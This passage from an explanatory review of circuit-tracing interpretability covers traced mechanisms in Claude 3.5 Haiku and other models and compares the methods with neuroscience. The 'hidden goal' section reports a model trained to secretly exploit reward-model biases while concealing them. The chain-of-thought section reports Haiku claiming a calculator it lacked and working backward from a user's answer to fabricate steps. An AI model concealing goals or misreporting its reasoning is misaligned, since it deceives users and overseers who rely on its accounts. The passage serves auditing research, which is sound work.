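The graph did recover relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the original study. Many features connected the "11" to the final token, and the most influential ones favoured larger numbers. Some were also active before the larger number in lists of prices or percentages, so they are not specific to dates.

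The features did not clearly reproduce the moving boundary of the 2023 circuit, in which the cut-off between suppressed and promoted years rises with the starting year. The feature in the first row, which had the strongest edge to "18", has nearly the same cut-off for every starting year, so it promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Other features look like entries in a lookup table. The feature for small numbers ranked 14th of 137 by influence but pushes in the wrong direction for this task, and the feature for even numbers has no clear counterpart in the 2023 circuit.

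Part of the mismatch may come from the selection method. Goodfire chose its features using one sentence, which favours those tuned to years near 11, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many sentences. Lindsey and colleagues also think that training transcoders to be sparse probably produced the narrow features, and they suggest comparing graphs for many different years.

Goodfire examined only direct contributions at the final token and did not switch any features off. The study therefore compares two descriptions of GPT-2 without testing which is right where they differ. A simple first test would be to suppress the even-number feature in GPT-2 itself and check whether odd answers become more likely after an odd starting year.

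## What traces have shown about language models

Most of the detailed findings come from Lindsey and colleagues and concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. Tracing worked on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases from among these successes. They present the cases as existence proofs that a mechanism operates on some prompts, though it may not operate on others. They labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions, so the results could not influence the labels.

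### From Dallas to Austin

On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. Both paths lead to "say Austin". Haiku also uses a shortcut. The graph has positive edges that run directly from Dallas features to Austin features.

Suppressing the Dallas group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that weren't capitals.

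The researchers also replaced Texas with California in the model's computation. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because disruption is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers inserted. Swaps that inserted a place other than a US state needed stronger activations.

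The experiments don't show how much of the answer normally comes from the two-step path and how much from the shortcut, since a strong enough California signal could override both. The two-step path also appears in other models. Llama's neurons fell into the same groups, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports similar graphs for Gemma 2 2B.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

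In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line. These features then feed into "say rabbit" features at the end of that line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word only when done at the line break. They also injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, which began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the second line ended in "verdant green" instead of "night".

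The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help set up "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku produce wording that led to "habit" instead.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words. The 70% figure doesn't settle which, because it shows that Haiku can write towards a word the researchers supply, but not how often it chooses one in advance on its own.

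### Planning in smaller open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit. Predicting a later word from the model's activations isn't enough to show planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead but doesn't need to plan.

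One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to select "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14B model reliably chose "an" when "an" was correct, doing so in more than 80% of cases. In its graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an".

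Setting the planning features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. Multiplying them by five helped when the models had failed. Neither change made much difference when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and the models choose it by default. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features, so the planning features work partly through the features for "a" and "an".

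On the couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, but their graphs showed little sign of a planned word. Near the end of the second line, attention heads read from the end of the first line and retrieve features for its sound. Changing those features made the 8B and 14B models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. But the altered lines didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original ones. When the researchers steered the models towards the new rhyme for the last word, the models found it about as often after the original line as after the altered one.

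So the Haiku result doesn't carry over to open models of up to 14 billion parameters, at least on this test. Model size, training or the type of transcoder might explain the difference. The 14B model did show some planning over a few words, with a "say night" feature active before it wrote "in the night".

### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues found that it computes the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. One path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get a last digit of 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A third path, of intermediate precision, also contributes.

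The features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" act like entries in a lookup table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs them. Leaving normalisation aside, the input $h(a,b)$ to a feature that reads both numbers is a contribution from $a$ plus a contribution from $b$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above the threshold too, and the feature will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers. The model first has to recognise particular combinations and then merge those that give the same result.

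The researchers suppressed each group in turn, as in the acronym tests. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number weakened the size path but didn't affect the last-digit path. Suppressing "ends in 6" did the reverse, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if a second 9 had replaced the 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the particular digits. The experiments support the separation of the two paths, but the graph doesn't predict what the last-digit path will produce when its features are suppressed.

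When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it gave a different account, in which it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in the same conversation and found the same features as before. The last-digit path roughly corresponds to the first step of Haiku's account, but the tens digit came from an estimate of the sum's size, which the account doesn't mention. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. This is only one exchange, but it shows that a model can give a plausible explanation of a calculation it did in another way.

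The same lookup feature is also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it helps Haiku work out the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" one, the predicted year changed to 1998, this time ending in the 8 that the inserted feature implies.

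### Recognising a name

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. But it completes the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is invented or at least obscure, so "Pickleball" is a guess.

According to the graphs, Haiku declines to answer by default in a conversation. Features active in any exchange between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

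When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku decline to answer the Jordan question, although the graph suggests it would. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

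Haiku made a real mistake that fits the same pattern when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku declined without any intervention. The mechanism seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether Haiku knows the fact it was asked for.

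### A model with a hidden goal

In the cases described so far, the researchers could have guessed much of what the model was doing from the question and answer. Tracing would be more valuable if it could reveal a motive that a model doesn't disclose. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a model that Marks and others had trained to have such a motive.

The hidden goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses during training. Marks and others gave the model fictional documents about a study of such biases. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself.

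Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary documents, one feature was active almost only where the text discussed the fictional study or its biases. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, the feature was active on all of them, whatever the topic. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem. Training had apparently tied the goal to the model's role as an assistant.

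Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the biased behaviour in three examples:

| Request | Biased behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Top law schools | Advises calling 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Top law schools | Advises voting | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | "Chocolate" | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

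The law-school percentages come from only 50 sampled responses, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. The soup graph was less clear than the others because most of the support for "Chocolate" came from general cooking features without passing through the bias features. Marks and others had directly trained the model to recommend chocolate, which seems to have created a separate tendency to do so alongside the broader goal.

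The researchers already knew the goal and had the documents describing it, so they could recognise relevant features. An auditor who suspected nothing in particular would find this much harder. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem using the present method would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

### Checking written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. As the addition example shows, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, so a model's work can be harder to check than it looks.

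Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to use the cosine of 23,423 in a longer calculation. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. In one case, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that would lead to 4. The graph showed Haiku working backward from the user's answer, with features for the user's "4" and for dividing by 5 both feeding into 0.8.

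Changing the user's suggested answer consistently changed the steps Haiku wrote to match. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it always reached the right answer, whatever the user suggested. The graphs don't explain why Haiku relied on the suggestion, because that depends on attention.

In these cases a person had to read each graph. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect mistakes automatically. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write out solutions and used per-layer transcoders to compute a graph for each step. They summarised each graph as a list of numbers, including how many features were active, how influential they were and how densely they were connected. A classifier learned to tell wrong steps from correct ones using only these numbers, without any feature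 labels.

The tests covered logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
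| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 61.6% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 69.6% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 57.0% |

The last column gives the better of the two possible results for each task. On arithmetic and GSM8K, a classifier trained on another task did worse than the best method that used no graph. The graph quantities that Zhao and colleagues measured apparently include no general sign of faulty reasoning. Compared with training on each task separately, training on all three together worked nearly as well on arithmetic and slightly better on GSM8K.

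To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier would also have to flag 37% of the correct ones. On GSM8K, it would have to flag about 80% of the correct steps to catch the same share of wrong ones. The other methods included simple classifiers trained on Llama's averaged activations. These scored little better than guessing, so a better-designed one might narrow the gap.

The shape of the graph contributed least, although Zhao and colleagues describe the wrong steps as having a structural fingerprint. The arithmetic score fell only from 92.5% to 90.9% without the measures of the graph's connections, but to 88.3% without the statistics on how active and influential the features were.

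The researchers traced one of Llama's arithmetic errors to a single feature. While working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. A last-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active, and when the researchers set it to zero, Llama wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These repairs show that changing a feature can correct an error, but two cases are too few to tell how often it would. The researchers also say that the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

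The same kind of summary may have other uses. Palit and colleagues applied it to graphs traced back from linear probes in Gemma 2 2B, where it predicted how accurate a probe would be at each layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) studies the problem in the cosine example, tracing selected tokens to build one compact graph per sentence of reasoning.

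Researchers have also used traces to find out what training changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model before and after training on long written reasoning, using graphs that show only the difference. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step. The largest contributors to this word were new features that promote backtracking, which the researchers call hesitation features. These features were also active when a typo in the prompt seemed to have caused confusion, so "Wait" doesn't always mean that the model has found a mistake.

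### One mechanism for several languages

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the antonym prompt from the discussion of attention in English and Chinese, and found that Haiku handles all three versions in much the same way. Shared features represent smallness and the request for an opposite, and lead to shared features for largeness. Separate features track the language and select the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

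The researchers could separately change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the smallness features with heat features made it give the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap required setting the features to about six times their normal activation.

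English still has an advantage in Haiku. The shared features often have stronger direct connections to English words, while other languages depend more on language-specific features. This could mean that models need a dominant language to develop shared features at all. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The training text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90%.

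They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l ,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $l$. A feature active only in French scores 0, one split equally between French and German scores 0.43, and one spread equally over all five languages scores 1.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle ones and fell again towards the output. A model trained on the other four languages without English showed the same pattern, so shared features don't depend on English. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in models with only four layers. A high score shows that a feature is active in several languages, but not that the model uses it in the same way in each. The attribution graphs provide evidence that it does,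 but only for a small set of simple sentences.

Harrasse and colleagues could also suppress one language and substitute another by changing a small set of features in the last layers. Their graphs suggest why the models perform worse in Arabic. The tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small fragments, and the first few layers have to reassemble the words before the model can process their meaning.

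### Tracing from pictures

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. A separate encoder turns each picture into 256 image tokens, and the language model processes these together with the words. The researchers label a feature that is active on an image token by looking at the pictures that activate it and at maps of the encoder's attention.

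In a 34-layer model, most features up to about layer 20 respond either to visual patterns or to words. Single features represent both what a thing looks like and what it means only in later layers. Researchers showed the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, which they had found in a graph for a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth. A picture of Mars also activated features for a space shuttle, although neither the picture nor the text contained one.

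The graphs also suggest why Gemma often says there are five fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. Gemma has features that can count objects in a picture. But the encoder strongly signals that the picture shows a hand, and features for hands activate the answer "five" strongly enough to override the count.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the Haiku experiments because the researchers ran them on the replacement model, not the original Gemma. The labels are also less certain because the attention maps sometimes miss the relevant part of a picture. Computing a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, and collecting the examples needed to label its roughly 1,000 features takes about another 20 hours.

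## Comparison with brain imaging and recording

Neuroscientists also try to explain behaviour from the activity of many connected units, but they can observe only a small part of that activity at a time. Comparing their methods with an attribution graph helps show which problems better data would solve.

### What each method records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, in small cubes of the brain called voxels. *Interoception of breathing and its relationship with anxiety* used a powerful 7-tesla scanner with voxels 1.5 mm wide and took an image every 2.3 seconds. If human cortex has roughly 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, each voxel averages over about 100,000 neurons. The images covered only a slab of the brain around the insula and midbrain.

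Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure electrical and magnetic signals outside the head. They are fast, but many different patterns of brain activity could produce the same readings. Calcium imaging and high-density electrodes can distinguish single cells. Connectomics maps the connections between cells, usually by electron microscopy of preserved tissue, but does not record their activity.

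| Method | Spatial detail | Timing | Neurons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 1.5 mm voxels in the study above | One image every 2.3 seconds | About 100,000 averaged in each voxel |
| EEG and MEG | Roughly a centimetre or more | Milliseconds | Large populations, never single cells |
| Calcium imaging | Single cells | Tenths of a second | From hundreds to nearly all of a larval zebrafish's roughly 100,000 |
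| High-density electrodes | Single cells near the probe | Under a millisecond | Hundreds per probe |
| Connectomics | Single synapses | None | About 139,000, the whole brain of an adult fruit fly |
| Activation record of Gemma 2 2B | Every neuron | Every layer and token | All 239,616 |

Except in the fMRI and Gemma rows, the figures are typical or landmark values, not limits. The electrode row describes probes such as Neuropixels 1.0, which records from 384 sites at once. The FlyWire project published the fly map in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

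fMRI can also do better than the study in the table. *Functional imaging of hippocampal layers using VASO and BOLD* used a specialised 7-tesla scanner to image separate layers of the hippocampus, but it lists covering a wider area without losing resolution or sensitivity as an outstanding challenge. One research group now images people at 10.5 tesla, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*.

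Researchers use the methods that separate single cells mostly in animals, which cannot answer a verbal question such as the one about Dallas. They can record from single human neurons only in special cases, such as when surgeons have implanted electrodes to treat epilepsy. To study how people answer questions in words, neuroscientists therefore rely mainly on the coarsest methods in the table.

### What a language model makes easier

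Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Olah admits to knowing little about neuroscience, but most of the advantages concern access to the system being studied, and neuroscientists would recognise them.

Researchers can record the response of every neuron in a language model to as many inputs as they like. The recording adds no noise, and the neurons don't fatigue. Researchers can also return to exactly the same neurons to measure something they missed, whereas a brain changes between sessions and a probe can't stay in place indefinitely.

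Researchers studying a language model also have the exact weight of every connection. A wiring diagram of a brain shows which cells connect but not how strongly one affects another. Olah adds that it doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Researchers have since learned to predict excitation or inhibition from images of many fly synapses, but they still can't read the connection strengths directly from the images.

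Interventions are also more precise in a model than in a brain. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light, to switch selected cells on or off. In a model, a researcher can set any activation to any value, leave everything else unchanged and run the same input again. Olah also describes "circuit editing", which changes individual weights. Cammarata and others rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and inserted the new version into the model.

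Two of the advantages apply best to image networks. These networks reuse the same weights across the image, so InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision, compared with about 150 million in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. A transformer also reuses its neurons at every token, but even a small one has far too many to study individually. Researchers can also generate an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron by starting with random noise and adjusting it gradually. This is harder with text because words can't be adjusted gradually, although Goodfire had some success by having a model write passages to activate chosen neurons.

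The last advantage is that many researchers can study the same network. For example, Olah and colleagues elsewhere all know which neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Researchers can also build on each other's work on Gemma, but outsiders can't with Haiku.

### The Dallas question in a scanner

Suppose researchers wanted to know whether people think of Texas before answering "Austin" to the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They could use fMRI to scan volunteers as they read this prompt and a simpler one, "the capital of Texas is", and compare the brain activity. The difference would show which regions are more active when the question needs an extra step.

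The researchers could also train a classifier to recognise volunteers' brain activity when they think about particular states. If the classifier then detected Texas during the Dallas question, that would be good evidence that the volunteers' brains had represented Texas. It wouldn't show that they had used Texas to find the answer, because the word "Dallas" might bring Texas to mind anyway. A question about the city's sports teams would be a useful control. If the classifier detected Texas just as clearly there, the researchers would learn little from its presence about how people find the capital.

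*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the same problem. Researchers can use activity across much of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

fMRI also couldn't show the order of the steps "Texas", "say a capital" and "Austin". A person who knows the answer needs perhaps a second or two, while the blood response that fMRI measures takes about five seconds to peak. MEG is fast enough to show "Texas" appearing before "Austin", if its sensors could tell the two apart, but it couldn't show which cells carried either one.

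The researchers also couldn't replace Texas with California in a volunteer's brain, the change that made Haiku answer "Sacramento". They couldn't even repeat the original trial exactly, because a volunteer who has answered once may remember saying "Austin".

### Complete activations, inferred features

These advantages apply to the activations, not to the features a transcoder infers from them. The transcoder's error, which is more than a fifth of the MLP output for Haiku, isn't random, so repeating the measurement doesn't average it away.

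Features are also harder to share. Two researchers who look up the same neuron in Gemma will find the same numbers, but if each trains a separate dictionary, they may get different features. Hu and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They cite evidence that individual features can change between training runs even when the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

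A graph of the model's own neurons avoids these problems, but even a complete record needs interpreting, as a well-known study from neuroscience demonstrates.

### A fully observable chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand the chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses circuits such as adders to change the numbers held in small stores called registers. A good analysis should lead towards this description.

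The researchers used a simulation that tracked all 3,510 transistors and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and counted each time a transistor switched on as a neuron firing.

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Groups of transistors with similar connections | How the groups work together to compute |
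| Lesions | 186 transistors needed for only one of the games | They perform basic operations, not parts of a game |
| Tuning | A few transistors that respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones examined aren't directly related to brightness |
| Regional averages | Rhythms similar to those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | An influence of the registers on the accumulator, which is real | An influence in the other direction, which it failed to find for *Pitfall* |
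| Dimensionality reduction | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | How the chip uses those signals |

Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal. Dimensionality reduction summarises many signals with a few components.

In a lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first frame. In 1,560 cases, none of the games worked. In another 200, two games failed. Another 186 transistors affected only one game, because each game needs different basic operations as it starts. Another game might need the same transistors, so it would be misleading to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" or "*Space Invaders* transistors", as someone who knew nothing about computers might.

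Several methods for studying language models resemble these analyses. Labelling a feature from the texts that activate it is like measuring tuning, and switching features off is a lesion experiment. A neuron's tuning may not show what it contributes in trained networks either. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay describes artificial neurons that responded only to certain objects but played no part in the network's overall ability to identify things.

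The wiring diagram made the simulation possible, and Jonas and Kording don't conclude that the data were useless. They think they would have learned more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for adders. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what. Researchers had something like such a theory for the Texas-to-California swap in Haiku, because they could state the expected answer in advance.

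The study also leaves open what a satisfying explanation would be. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that it should summarize the computation accurately and in few bits. The simulation is accurate but far too detailed to count as a summary. Pruning and grouping make attribution graphs short enough to read, but somewhat less accurate.

### What critics replied

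Some critics think the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that the two are "not really comparable". He thinks a few researchers' failure to understand a chip is weak evidence about what a whole field could achieve over decades with specialised tools and theories. But he agrees that data alone are not enough.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, gives a more specific reason to doubt the comparison. Engineers keep a computer's layers separate so that the same program can run on different hardware. The state of one transistor therefore has little to do with what is happening in a game the computer is running. Brains and trained networks have no such separation. Learning adjusts their parts in small steps according to how the whole performs, which may tie the parts more closely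 to things in the outside world. This would help explain why researchers have found interpretable units in language models and single neurons in human brains that respond to Jennifer Aniston.

This explanation is plausible, though the essay presents it as a guess, and it doesn't remove the difficulty with tuning that Lindsay describes. The essay concludes that researchers can find meaningful variables in both brains and language models, and can sometimes control them, but can't yet give a full mechanical account of either.

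In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster objects that Jonas and Kording removed parts but never stimulated small groups of them and watched what happened next. Someone who did this could learn how one transistor works, then how a few form a logic gate, and eventually how the gates form an adder. This is harder to do with a brain because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a comparable hierarchy. Tracing has a similar problem when researchers decide which features belong in one supernode.

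### Removing parts in combination

Another weakness of the chip study is that it disabled only one transistor at a time. If two parts can each do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested a remedy based on the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a group's result fairly among its members.

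To calculate it, imagine switching on a network's units one by one in some order and noting how much each unit raises the score. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, $S$ is the set already on when unit $i$ joins, and $v$ is the network's score. Suppose that either of two units is enough for a score of 1. Whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of ½. Removing them one at a time would give each a value of 0.

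Fakhar and Hilgetag used a small artificial network that played *Space Invaders*, scoring 337 on average compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. When they removed parts in combination, neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron in the network.

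Removing parts in combination could also help with language models, where switching off a single feature often does little. But computing Shapley values takes far more runs than removing one unit at a time. Even 20 units can be on or off in about a million combinations, and Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample 1,000 orderings of the units for their tiny network. A Shapley value also averages over networks with most of their units missing, so it may not describe a unit's role in the intact network.

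### Where biology is better placed

A well-designed experiment can reveal how a system is organised without a complete record of its activity. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can hold the movement plan and restore it in the other.

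The researchers recorded only a small fraction of the mouse's neurons, but their competing explanations predicted different results. In a similar experiment on a language model, researchers could suppress the "Texas" signal in two places where a graph shows it, first separately and then together, and check whether it reappears in later layers.

Biologists also have better-defined units. A neuron is a cell with a boundary, and its existence doesn't depend on how anyone analyses the data. Researchers can identify many types of neuron by the genes they express and study the same type in different animals. Language-model features have no comparable marker that is independent of the analysis.

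The advantage is smaller at larger scales. Jonas and Kording note that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into regions, and that cells within one region can respond very differently. Hu and colleagues describe evidence that researchers can still read information about a task from a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding those that respond selectively to it. Neuroscientists therefore also have to decide whether single cells are the right units of explanation.

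### Borrowing in both directions

Interpretability researchers have borrowed ideas from neuroscience as well as lesion experiments. Sparse autoencoders are related to sparse coding, which neuroscientists studied in the 1990s as a possible explanation for how the visual cortex represents images. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) cites this work. As its title suggests, a unit can score well on readability without being evidence of anything the network has learned, and this caution applies to both fields.

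The method has now returned to neuroscience. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) added a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging from the visual cortex of 256 mice. One of the model's tasks is to identify which pattern of moving stripes a mouse was looking at. The autoencoder rewrote 64 of the transformer's internal values as 192 features, with at most 20 active at once.

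| | Transformer alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for direction of movement (guessing: 12.5%) | about 45% | above 40% |
| Accuracy for speed of the stripes (guessing: 20%) | about 45% | above 40% |
| Variance explained in the mouse's running speed | about 57% | about 52% |
| Share of stripe patterns that activate a typical unit | 90% | 40% |

The features were more selective than the original units, and some were active mainly for one genetic type of neuron, although nobody had trained the model to distinguish cell types. Removing the features for one property made the model worse at processing that property.

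Some of this follows from the design. An autoencoder that allows only 20 active features will tend to produce selective ones. It also sits directly before the model's final linear step, so removing a feature is almost certain to change the output. The researchers worked out what each feature responds to from the transformer's confident predictions, not directly from what the mice saw. The features describe how POYO+ processes the recordings, and showing that a mouse's brain uses the same features would take further experiments on mice.

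The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* calls this kind of work ironic because scientists now need models of their own scientific models. The essay also describes a transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers tried to extract the law of gravity from it, they got different laws from different parts of the data.

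The same caution applies when researchers use language models to predict brain activity. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested several models on brain recordings of people reading and listening to sentences, and GPT-2 predicted the recordings especially well. A good prediction shows that the model's activity is related to the brain's, but not that GPT-2 and the people processed the sentences through the same steps.

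Another essay, The Transmitter's *Trading places*, is pessimistic about borrowing in either direction. In the worst case, fully understanding a circuit takes a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Interventions can also suggest that a function sits in one part of a network when changes elsewhere would have the same effect. The essay argues that neuroscientists keep using tools with known failures largely because they have nothing better. It still describes the exchange as valuable, if only for exposing these weaknesses.

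In 2026 Olah appealed to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. The talk isn't public, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays? (part 1)* (2026) gives one attendee's account. Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that researchers who can't understand the models probably won't understand the brain either. The attendee accepted both points but thought they were poorly suited to the audience, because many scientists who care mainly about intelligent systems have already moved to AI research, and those still in neuroscience tend to want to understand animals and their brains.

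## Limits of resolution and coverage

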